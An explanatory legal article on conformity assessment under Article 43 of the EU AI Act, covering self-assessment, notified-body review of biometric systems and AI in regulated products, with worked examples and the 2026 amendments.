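# Article 43 of the EU AI Act: conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems

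## What does Article 43 require, and how does a provider assess its own system?

Article 43 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets out how a company must show that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before the system goes on sale or into use in the EU. The Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024. Two years later, legislators amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which rewrote part of Article 43 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

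Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk AI system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which make up Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. They cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider is responsible for the assessment. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An organisation that only uses the system in its work is a deployer and does not carry out the assessment. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system, and no outside body reviews it before it reaches customers.

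### Which systems count as high-risk

Article 6 sets out two ways for an AI system to be high-risk, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain with examples. Under the first, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. The software that controls an insulin pump is a typical case.

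A system can also be classified as high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. This classification depends on the system's purpose, whatever its technology.

Both definitions have limits. Since July 2026, software that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that do not materially influence a decision. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's commentary, gives document sorting as an example and adds that the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A provider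 that relies on the exemption must still write down its reasoning and register the system. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's draft recognises no exemption for systems that leave the final decision to a person.

### The product-safety model

The drafters took the procedure from the New Legislative Framework, three legal texts from 2008 and 2019 that serve as the template for EU laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and many other goods. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), describes the parts of the procedure in a non-binding guide for companies.

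Under this template, the law states the essential requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. One of three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) drafts these at the Commission's request. Drafting usually takes about three years. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal has cited one, a manufacturer that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Where suitable standards are lacking, the Commission can adopt technical rules, called common specifications, with the same effect. The standards for the AI Act are late, which matters most for biometric systems.

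A notified body is an independent organisation, public or private, that a member state has designated to assess products. The product law determines whether a manufacturer needs one. Either way, the manufacturer then signs a declaration and affixes the CE marking, which lets the product circulate throughout the EU. AESIA cautions that the marking indicates conformity but does not prove it. For many products, only the manufacturer has carried out the assessment.

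Article 43 applies this template to AI by sorting high-risk systems into three groups. The table combines the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page with the 2026 amendment.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (all listed areas except biometrics) | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | Internal control, or examination of the quality management system and technical documentation (Annex VII). Internal control is open only to providers that have applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body |
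| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section A | The procedure in the product's own law, with the Section 2 requirements added | The manufacturer or a notified body, depending on that law |

A system that is both a regulated product and an Annex III use follows the product law. For uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, Article 43(2) requires the provider to assess its own system, whether or not a standard exists to guide it. This applies to the maker of exam-grading software, for example.

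### The checks in Annex VI

Annex VI is very short. It contains three checks, all of which the provider carries out.

The provider first checks that its quality management system, the documented policies and procedures that Article 17 requires, has every element listed in that article. AESIA counts thirteen, including a strategy for regulatory compliance, procedures for design, testing and data management, a system for reporting serious incidents, and a statement of who in the company is responsible for what.

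Next the provider examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets each of the Section 2 requirements. Annex IV prescribes the contents of this file, which covers the system's design, data, testing and performance. AESIA divides the work into steps: gather the documents, check that they cover Articles 8 to 15, assess the system against each article, and record how the assessment was done. The provider can assess some requirements by reading the documents, but others call for trials or tests of the system. Annex VI relies on the testing that Article 9 already requires during development and does not require new tests at this stage, so sparse test records make the assessment less thorough.

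Last, the provider verifies that its design and development of the system and its post-market monitoring (the collection of data on how the system performs after sale) match the technical documentation. This guards against documentation that describes a different system from the one the engineers built. AESIA advises giving the task to qualified people who know the system. Annex VI does not require them to be independent of the development team.

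The system has then passed the assessment. Internal control involves no certificate. The provider keeps a record of the procedure and has to hand it over only if a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks AI systems on the market, asks for it.

After the assessment, the 2024 Regulation requires three formalities. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the system, names any standards applied and makes the provider responsible for compliance. It must keep the declaration available to authorities for ten years. It also affixes the CE marking, which for software can be a digital mark that users can easily reach through the interface. Finally, it registers itself and the system in an EU database before sale. Most entries are public, but those for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Critical-infrastructure systems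 go into national registers.

### An example: a tool that screens CVs

Suppose a company with 60 employees sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, another law firm's summary, confirms that screening CVs is one of the high-risk employment uses in Annex III. The software is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The Article 6(3) exemption does not apply, because scoring people on their work history is profiling. The software therefore falls under point 4 of Annex III, and the company follows the internal control procedure.

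The company first confirms that it has working procedures, such as who approves a new version of the model and how a customer's complaint reaches the engineers. It then checks the technical documentation to see which past applications trained the model and whether they represent the people who will apply. It also checks how often the ranking goes wrong and for whom, what the recruiter sees, and whether the recruiter can overrule the ranking. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups of applicants, so if the error rate is higher for older candidates, the company has to decide whether the difference is acceptable and be ready to defend that decision later.

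The consistency check might reveal a more ordinary problem, such as a file that still describes the old dataset after the developers retrained the model on data from a new customer. The company then has to update the file, and probably repeat its tests, before it signs the declaration. If the tool runs on another firm's language model, the company also needs information that only that firm has. Article 25(4) requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply.

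An employer that buys the finished tool is a deployer. According to Data Protection Report, an employer becomes a provider if it sells or offers the tool under its own brand, or builds its own agent to sift CVs. It then has to do everything described above.

The 60-person company can claim some relief. Small and medium-sized enterprises may submit the technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up. The 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, the next size class up. It also allowed all small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies to simplify parts of their quality management system, which previously only microenterprises could do. Neither form of relief lowers the Section 2 requirements that the AI system itself must meet.

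### What a provider can test, and what it can only document

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's obligations into 66 verification activities under eleven headings. It classifies 13 of them as tests, which are empirical evaluations of the system, and 53 as controls, which are checks of processes, safeguards or documents.

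| Heading | Activities | Tests | What the tests examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | 7 | 5 | Extreme loads, data drift, injected faults, attacks, calibration |
| Fairness | 5 | 2 | Gaps in the data, fairness metrics across protected groups |
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | Explanations of individual outputs |
| Privacy and data governance | 9 | 1 | Encryption |
| Risk management | 9 | 1 | Monitoring for anomalies after sale |
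| Technical documentation | 5 | 1 | Performance and validation evidence |
| Society and environment | 3 | 1 | Energy use |
| Human oversight | 7 | 0 | |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 | |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 | |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 | |

The table reflects what these researchers found in standards, audit manuals and the literature, so its zeros do not prove that human oversight cannot be tested. For oversight, the researchers list checks such as confirming that an operator can take control of the system, but one could also run an experiment by showing recruiters a set of wrong rankings and counting how many they correct. Some of the listed activities, such as appointing an ethics committee, also go beyond Articles 8 to 15. Even so, if a provider worked from a list like this, about four fifths of its assessment would consist of checking its own arrangements and records.

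In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) went through a self-assessment from start to finish. They assessed the facial emotion recognition in an art installation, where a webcam reads a viewer's expression and the film changes accordingly. They used the AI assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire and covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed reliability and fairness but, for lack of time, left out other dimensions that also carried medium risk.

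They began by rebuilding the installation's original model, which sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It classified 53.88% of the validation images correctly, but its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when treating all four options as equally likely would give 25%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread probability across the options, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39. The training images also carried no information on age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked the model for fairness.

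The researchers then built a larger model, added a third collection of images and labelled the faces by demographic group. The new model reached 68.19% accuracy on test images, above the assessment's 60% minimum, and its average confidence rose to 78.7%. Its accuracy is not strictly comparable with the earlier model's, which was measured on validation images before the dataset changed. Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men. The gap between the best and worst served racial groups was 7.85 percentage points, which the researchers considered acceptable. Accuracy was only 45.61% for people aged 70 and over. The researchers did not fix this because they could not find more images of old people and the installation was not mainly for that age group. They concluded that the system satisfied the catalogue on both dimensions.

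The exercise improved the system, because looking for evidence exposed faults that the headline accuracy did not show. It also illustrates how much discretion an assessor has, since the people who built the model decided which gaps were tolerable. Autischer and colleagues note that an independent assessment would have provided additional validation. An outsider might also have asked whether the new model is overconfident. If the 78.7% confidence and the 68.19% accuracy describe the same images, it is overconfident by about ten points. Buscemi and colleagues include calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, in their list of tests.

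None of this was a legal conformity assessment. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it is not the same as following the Annex VI or Annex VII procedure. The researchers covered two of the six dimensions, and a real provider would also have needed a quality management system, full technical documentation and post-market monitoring. Because emotion recognition is a biometric use, the assessment would also have had to involve a notified body in the absence of harmonised standards or common specifications.

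### Should providers judge themselves?

Recital 125 of the 2024 Regulation gives the legislators' reasons. Professional certifiers' experience is in product safety, and the uses in Annex III carry a different kind of risk. The recital therefore limits third-party assessment outside regulated products, at least in an initial phase, with biometrics as the exception. This reasoning concerns who was available to do the work and does not imply that providers are better judges.

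The objection to self-assessment is that the provider has a financial interest in the result and decides for itself what counts as good enough, and no outsider sees the assessment before the system is in use. The harm can also be harder to notice than with other products. People notice when a lift fails, but an applicant whom a ranking tool has pushed down the list will usually never learn of it, and so will not complain.

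Defenders of the scheme can point to the authorities' powers after a system is sold. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and training data, and in some cases the source code, and they can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. Under the 2026 amendment, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain the same documentation through the market surveillance authorities. If the company that built a CV tool also developed its underlying general-purpose model, supervision passes to the Commission's AI Office, which can inspect premises and impose fines. The maximum fine for a provider that breaches its obligations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps, the lower amount applies.

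These are serious powers, but they work only if authorities check the systems. An authority can learn from the database that a tool exists, but not whether it was assessed properly. The 2026 amendment cites delays in setting up the national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. When victims cannot see the harm, deterrence depends on authorities investigating without waiting for a complaint.

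Article 43(5) lets the Commission update Annexes VI and VII in light of technical progress. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can also adopt a delegated act, without new legislation, to subject the uses in points 2 to 8 to all or part of the notified-body procedure in Annex VII. It must consider how effectively internal control prevents or minimises risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have adequate capacity and resources. Parliament or the Council can block such an act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

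As of July 2026 the Commission had not used this power. According to Recital 43 of the amending regulation, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves notified bodies, and the new list of codes for designating those bodies has no entry for the other Annex III areas, such as employment and education. The Commission probably could not have judged the effectiveness of internal control by then, since the duty for Annex III systems begins only on 2 December 2027. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must report to them on it nine months before the term ends, around the start of November 2028, when providers will have been assessing themselves for eleven months.

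## When must a notified body assess a biometric system, and what does it examine?

Biometrics is the only area of Annex III in which Article 43 can require an outside assessor. Recital 54 of the 2024 Regulation helps explain why: errors in identifying people at a distance can lead to biased results, particularly by age, ethnicity, race, sex and disability.

Point 1 of Annex III covers three kinds of system:

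- **Remote biometric identification** recognises people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical traits with a database. A system that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a door, falls outside this category.
- **Biometric categorisation** sorts people by a sensitive or protected attribute, such as age or sex, which the system infers from their biometric data.
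- **Emotion recognition** infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice.

Article 5 bans some uses of each of these biometric systems, and a conformity assessment cannot make those uses lawful. Emotion recognition at work and in schools, for example, is banned except for medical or safety reasons.

### When the provider may choose

A provider of a biometric system may choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications. Article 43 lists four situations in which the provider must use the notified-body procedure in Annex VII.

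| Situation | Procedure |
|---|---|
| The provider has applied the harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider's choice |
| No harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available | Notified body |
| A harmonised standard exists, but the provider has applied none or only part of it | Notified body |
| Common specifications fill the gap left by missing standards, but the provider has not applied them | Notified body |
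| The Official Journal cites a standard with a restriction | Notified body, for the restricted part only |

Assessment by a notified body is therefore the default for biometric systems. A provider may assess its own system only if it follows an official technical standard, so if no such standard exists, it must use a notified body. In Annex III's other areas, providers assess their own systems even without standards.

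Article 43(1) does not make fully clear whether a biometric provider can avoid a notified body when standards cover only some of the Section 2 requirements. Article 43(3) allows manufacturers of regulated products to do so only if they apply standards "covering all requirements" of Section 2, but Article 43(1) lacks those words. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, take the stricter view that a biometric provider has a choice only if standards or specifications are available and it has applied them fully. This reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because otherwise a provider that applied a single standard on logging could avoid outside scrutiny of its system's accuracy.

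### What the notified body examines

Jacobs and colleagues trace Annex VII to Module H1, a procedure in the EU's template for product laws that combines an audit of the company with an examination of the product's design. They argue that AI needs both because a single inspection proves little if a system keeps learning or if nobody can reliably predict its behaviour. An assessor therefore also has to know how the company detects and corrects problems. All four researchers work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, so they have a professional stake in outside assessment, but their argument does not depend on who performs the audit.

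The European Commission's *Annex VII* page gives the full procedure. The provider applies to a notified body and lists every AI system that its quality management system covers. It includes the technical documentation for each AI system, the documents on the quality management system, and a description of how it keeps the quality management system effective. It also declares that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. Article 45 requires notified bodies to inform one another of refusals, which makes it harder for providers to shop around for a lenient assessor.

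The notified body first decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17, and it must give reasons for its decision. If the body approves the system, the provider must keep that system working.

The provider files a further application for the specific AI system it wants to sell. The notified body examines the system's technical documentation against the Section 2 requirements, and must accept the simplified documentation form from a smaller company. Where relevant, it also receives full access to the training, validation and testing data, limited to what it needs for the task. The provider can grant this access remotely, for example through an API, which lets one program query another.

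If the provider does not provide enough evidence, the notified body can demand more, including further tests. If the provider's own tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself, which is a major difference from internal control.

The notified body may access the trained model, including its parameters (the numerical values that training produces), only if it needs this access to judge conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and submits a reasoned request. The laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.

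This restriction makes little difference for many questions. An assessor can test whether a face-identification system makes more mistakes with older women by running suitable photographs through it. Access to the parameters matters more for finding hidden faults, such as a backdoor that makes the system ignore one particular face. Ordinary test images would probably never trigger the backdoor, so the assessor might not realise there was a reason to ask for access.

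If the system passes, the notified body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate, which identifies the system and states the conclusions and any conditions. If the system fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Article 44 also requires an appeal procedure.

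Under Article 44, a certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years. The notified body can extend it for up to four years at a time after a reassessment. The body can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem in time.

After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically to check that it still applies its quality management system, and can run further tests on certified systems during those audits. The provider must admit the auditors to the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems, and must tell the notified body about planned changes. Annex VII sets no interval between audits, so their value will depend on how often notified bodies conduct them. Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control has no equivalent to this surveillance.

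### One face-identification system in three cases

Suppose a company sells software that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of banned fans, in a country where this is legal. Suppose also that the Official Journal by then cites standards for all the Section 2 requirements.

If the company applies every standard in full, it can choose internal control or a notified body. Internal control will usually be quicker and cheaper, although a cautious stadium owner might insist on a certificate from a notified body.

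**The company applies only part of the standards.** It leaves out only the one on bias, because its engineers prefer their own way of comparing error rates between groups. The company must use a notified body, even if its method is better than the standard's. The notified body has to carry out the whole procedure, because Article 43(1) limits the assessment to the affected part only when a standard was published in the Official Journal with a restriction. The work may still be lighter in practice, since Article 40 grants a presumption of conformity for the parts of a standard that the company followed. Even so, the rule gives companies a reason to choose the standard method over a better one of their own.

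**The customer is a police force** that wants to use the software to search recorded footage for suspects. If the company has applied every standard in full, it can still assess its own software, without outside review. Otherwise it must follow Annex VII, and the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead of one the company chooses. The same applies to sales to immigration and asylum authorities. For EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor takes this role.

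Article 43 gives no reason for the police rule, but the Act's confidentiality provisions suggest one. Article 78 restricts the disclosure of sensitive information about police and border systems. Where such an authority has developed its own system, the technical documentation must stay on its premises, and only market surveillance staff with security clearance may see it. These restrictions would make it difficult for a commercial assessor to examine the system.

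Using a public authority also removes a conflict of interest. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised relying on private assessors under contract to the providers they assess. Under Article 74(8), the authority for police systems must be a data protection authority or a body that meets equivalent conditions, which should make it independent of both the police and the provider.

The arrangement creates another conflict, however, because the same authority supervises the software after the sale. If the software led to wrongful arrests, the authority would have to investigate a product it had approved, and any fault it found could discredit its own assessment. Article 43 does not require the authority to assign assessment and supervision to separate teams.

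### Systems under the AI Office

A 2026 amendment added Article 75(1e), which makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for third-party assessments of the high-risk systems it supervises. These include systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or corporate group, with several exceptions, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

Regulated products are among the exceptions for systems built on a company's own model, so the arrangement will mainly affect biometric systems. One example is a tool that infers callers' emotions from their voices and runs on its developer's own general-purpose model.

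The provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the work to a notified body. That body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it inadequately. This gives the provider less influence over its assessor, although the provider still pays the notified body directly. It does not increase the supply of assessors, because the AI Office depends on the same notified bodies as everyone else.

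The new rule also overlaps with the one for police customers. Article 75 exempts certain systems that law enforcement authorities provide, but it has no matching exemption for systems they buy. If a company built a face-identification tool on its own general-purpose model and sold it to the police, Article 43(1) would assign the assessment to the national market surveillance authority, while Article 75(1e) would make the AI Office responsible. The amendment contains no explicit rule to resolve the overlap.

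### Use before the assessment is complete

Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to authorise a specific high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete. The authority can do this only for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation applies only in the authority's own country and for a limited period, and the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay.

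The authority may grant the authorisation only if it concludes that the system meets the Section 2 requirements. It must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the authorisation was justified. If it was not, the authority must withdraw it.

Police or civil protection authorities can start using a system before they have the authorisation if the case is urgent, either for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request authorisation during or immediately after the use. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and discard all the results. This protects against further use of the results, but it cannot undo a search or an arrest already made.

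### Standards and common specifications in late 2026

The first AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, appeared in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026. As of early December, it was the only AI Act standard known to have been cited there.

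EN 18286 gives biometric providers a recognised way to prepare for the first part of the notified body's examination, but it does not give them a choice of procedure. That choice depends on standards for the Section 2 requirements, whereas EN 18286 covers the quality management system required by Article 17, which is in Section 3.

The standards that could allow providers to use internal control cover risk management, human oversight and logging, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, data quality, and bias. Nannini, Smith and colleagues reported in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that all six were still working drafts in early 2026 and had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. To save time, they planned to publish the six most delayed drafts directly after a successful enquiry vote.

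The timetable looks tight, judging by EN 18286. Its public enquiry ended in January 2026, and it was cited nine months later. If the other drafts completed their enquiries in December 2026 and moved at the same pace, they would be cited in September 2027, less than three months before the duties for biometric systems begin. The shortcut could speed this up, but companies would still need time to apply the standards.

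Common specifications could fill the gap, and Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt them if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline and no suitable standard is likely to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. In July 2026, Recital 40 of the amending regulation listed common specifications among the delayed forms of support, and none is known to have appeared since.

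Applying a standard can exempt a biometric provider from outside assessment, so the people who write the standards help decide how much scrutiny these systems receive. Nannini and colleagues note that confidentiality rules cover the working drafts. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency in how the standards are drafted (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

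### Who can carry out the assessments

Every member state must have at least one notifying authority, the public body that checks and designates notified bodies. The rules on designation have applied since 2 August 2025, but progress varies by country. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 made AgID, the national digital agency, a notifying authority.

The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, says on its *Notification* page that Germany planned to rely on the authorities that already designate assessors under product laws. The regulator itself handles radio equipment. This plan works for products, but biometric software has no product law of its own, so the existing structures do not determine who would designate its assessors.

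Nannini and colleagues found no designated notified bodies as of April 2026. Article 35 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list, but no newer official count has surfaced. It is therefore unclear whether any member state has designated one since.

A body applying to become a notified body must prove its competence, preferably through accreditation. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies favours EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for bodies that perform Annex VII assessments. A standard for auditors of management systems would be too narrow, because Annex VII also requires the notified body to examine the technical documentation. After a member state notifies the Commission of a body, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the body has an accreditation certificate and two months if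 it does not.

Each notified body may assess only the kinds of system it is designated for, so the total number of bodies will not show how much capacity exists for each kind. The codes that define these designations are in Annex XIV, which the 2026 amendment introduced. Three cover biometrics: AIB 0201 for remote identification, AIB 0202 for categorisation and AIB 0203 for emotion recognition. Eight more describe the underlying technology, such as AIH 0202 for audio and AIH 0204 for images and video. The stadium software would fall under AIB 0201 and AIH 0204, so a body designated only for emotion recognition from audio could not certify it.

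If neither the missing standards nor a suitable notified body is available when the duties begin on 2 December 2027, Article 43 gives the stadium company no way to bring its system to market. The company could not assess the system itself, however thorough its tests. An Article 46 authorisation would require exceptional reasons, and keeping banned fans out of a stadium is unlikely to qualify.

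## How is AI inside a regulated product assessed?

A company that puts AI into a medical device, a toy or a lift must already follow a product law with its own conformity assessment procedure. Article 43(3) adds the AI assessment to that procedure, so the company does not go through two. The paragraph applies to products under the eleven laws in Section A of Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced the paragraph in July 2026 with a more demanding version.

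The provider, normally the product's manufacturer, follows the assessment procedure in the product law, and the Section 2 requirements become part of that assessment. The quality management system that Article 17 requires must now pass an assessment too. Article 43(3) also applies parts of Annex VII, the notified-body procedure for biometric systems.

| Part of Annex VII | What it adds to the product procedure | Origin |
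|---|---|---|
| Point 3 | Assessment of the quality management system | Added in 2026 |
| Points 4.3 to 4.5 | Access to training and test data, further tests and, as a last resort, access to the trained model | 2024 text |
| Point 4.6, fifth paragraph | Retraining if the training data fail the requirements | 2024 text |
| Point 5 | Continuing audits of the quality management system | Added in 2026 |

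In November 2025, the Commission proposed adding the quality management assessment but deleting the points on data and testing. BSI (2026), a certification company and notified body, objected that biased or incomplete data could then go undetected. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that some product procedures consist only of an audit of the company, so in those cases the proposal would not have required any outsider to test the AI system. The adopted text requires both the quality management assessment and the checks on data and testing.

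By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that limit specific AI Act duties where a product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. These acts must not lower the overall level of protection.

### An AI diagnostic device

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. The software is itself a medical device, so the company starts with the Medical Devices Regulation, which sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Suppose the software falls into class IIb. A notified body must assess devices in class IIa or higher, and that requirement makes their AI high-risk under the AI Act. The Medical Device Coordination Group, or MDCG (2025), explains this in non-binding guidance endorsed by the member states' AI Board. The AI Act does not move the device into a higher medical class.

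The company can then choose between the Medical Devices Regulation's two routes for class IIb. One combines an audit of the quality management system with a review of the technical documentation. The other involves examining a representative specimen and checking production. Suppose the company takes the audit route.

The manufacturer can add the elements the AI Act requires, such as data governance and logging, to its existing quality management system instead of building a second set of procedures. It keeps a single technical file for both the AI Act and the product law. That file must also show, for example, which hospitals and age groups the training images came from and how a radiologist can overrule the software.

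The notified body audits the company and checks the file against both laws. If it doubts the results for children, it can use its Annex VII powers to look at the training images or run its own tests. Once the software passes, the company can affix the CE marking.

Testing of this kind needs patient data. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the European association of medical-device notified bodies, listed two difficulties: manufacturers and notified bodies must arrange access to training data while respecting data protection law, and notified bodies need good datasets of their own that are independent of the manufacturer. Without independent datasets, a notified body may test the fracture software on images that the manufacturer selected.

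The notified body also does not have to examine the file of every device. Before it issues a certificate, the Medical Devices Regulation requires it to examine at least one representative device from each generic group for class IIb, and from each category for class IIa. MDCG considers that these sampling rules also apply to AI devices. If the company sold four similar programs, the notified body might examine the training data of only one before all four went on sale. MDCG's guidance dates from June 2025, before the amendment, but it probably still holds on this point because the new Article 43(3) keeps the product law's procedure as the framework.

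### When a manufacturer can avoid a notified body

Articles 6(1) and 43(3) appear to contradict each other. Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk only if the product must undergo third-party assessment. Article 43(3) sets a condition for manufacturers of products with high-risk AI that want to avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. But if those manufacturers don't need third-party assessment, their AI should not be high-risk, and the condition would apply to nobody.

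The solution is to separate classification from the choice of procedure. Jacobs and colleagues, writing about the text before it was amended, argued that a product should be classified as if its manufacturer had applied no standards. On their reading, if the product would then need assessment by a notified body, its AI is high-risk, whatever procedure the manufacturer later uses. Recital 20 of the amending regulation supports this reading by confirming that manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI can still rely on harmonised standards where the product law allows it.

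For example, a toymaker that applies the harmonised toy standards checks its own product, and otherwise a notified body examines a specimen. Suppose a toy car has an AI system that stops the motor when a child's fingers come near the wheels. The car would need a notified body if the toymaker did not apply the standards, so the AI is high-risk. The toymaker can still avoid the notified body if it has applied standards covering all the relevant toy requirements, and AI standards or common specifications covering all the Section 2 requirements. Those AI standards and specifications are still missing, so in practice the toymaker cannot use this option.

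A sentence added in 2026 makes this less clear. Under it, manufacturers need not use a notified body merely because their product contains high-risk AI as a safety component, if the product law itself does not require one. A toymaker that has applied the toy standards but no AI standards might argue that it therefore needs no notified body. It is safer to assume that the condition about AI standards still applies, because the toymaker's reading would make that condition pointless and recital 20 describes manufacturers as relying on standards to comply with both laws.

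The amendment also removed AI from the high-risk category in Article 6(1) if the product containing it needs third-party assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals.

### Products that are also Annex III uses

Some systems are high-risk on both grounds. Software that ranks patients in an emergency department falls under Annex III and may also be a medical device. If only Annex III applied, the provider would assess its own system. Under the amended Article 43(3), the product law takes precedence, so a notified body must be involved if the software is a class IIa device or higher.

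The rule could also reduce scrutiny. It applies to any high-risk system "covered by" a product law, which on a literal reading includes class I medical devices that manufacturers certify themselves. Emotion-recognition software in that class would then not need a notified body, though it would need one if it were not a medical device and no standards were available. The legislators may not have intended this, since the parts of Annex VII that Article 43(3) applies presuppose a notified body.

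### Machinery leaves Article 43

Machinery no longer falls under Article 43. The amendment moved it from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which also covers cars and aircraft. The Section 2 requirements apply to Section B products only through each product's own law.

The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. The acts must reflect the AI Act's Section 2 requirements and its duties on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity.

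A factory robot might use machine learning to stop when a worker comes close. The Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment for safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That wording may not cover a robot whose model no longer changes after training. Even when a notified body is involved, the amendment does not oblige the Commission to carry over Annex VII, which provides for audits and access to training data. The notified body might therefore examine a specimen of the robot without ever auditing the company's quality management system.

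### Procedures written for other products

Jacobs and colleagues found that gap across the product laws as they stood before the amendment. They built a table of every assessment procedure and every product category, and marked which procedures a manufacturer may use for each category, alone or in combination. Most of the procedures come from a common EU set of modules, labelled A to H. For example, in module A the manufacturer checks its own production, and in module B a notified body examines a specimen or the design.

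Every module was available for some product. Module H1, the model for Annex VII, was rare and appeared mainly in the laws on lifts and cableways. Several common modules, including B, C, F and G, require no audit of the quality management system. An assessor could therefore have approved an AI system without checking how its manufacturer would notice if it became less accurate or more biased after sale. The new Article 43(3) addresses this criticism for products that remain in Section A and go to a notified body, because the assessment and later audits now apply whichever module the manufacturer uses.

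The researchers' objection to the classification rule still holds, because whether a product's AI is high-risk depends on product laws that legislators mostly wrote without AI in mind. If a law treats a product as safe enough for self-assessment, the product's AI is not classified as high-risk, even if it makes the product more dangerous. Recital 64 of the 2024 Regulation acknowledges that AI can create risks that product laws do not address. Jacobs and colleagues note that the medical-device and machinery laws partly compensate by requiring outside assessment for some kinds of software, but most other product laws have no such rule.

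Their strongest example is custom-made medical devices, which the Medical Devices Regulation exempts from third-party assessment unless they are class III implants. Diagnostic software made to order for one patient could therefore be in the highest risk class and still not be subject to any of the AI Act's high-risk rules, including the Section 2 requirements. Such software is probably uncommon today, but personalised medicine could make it more common.

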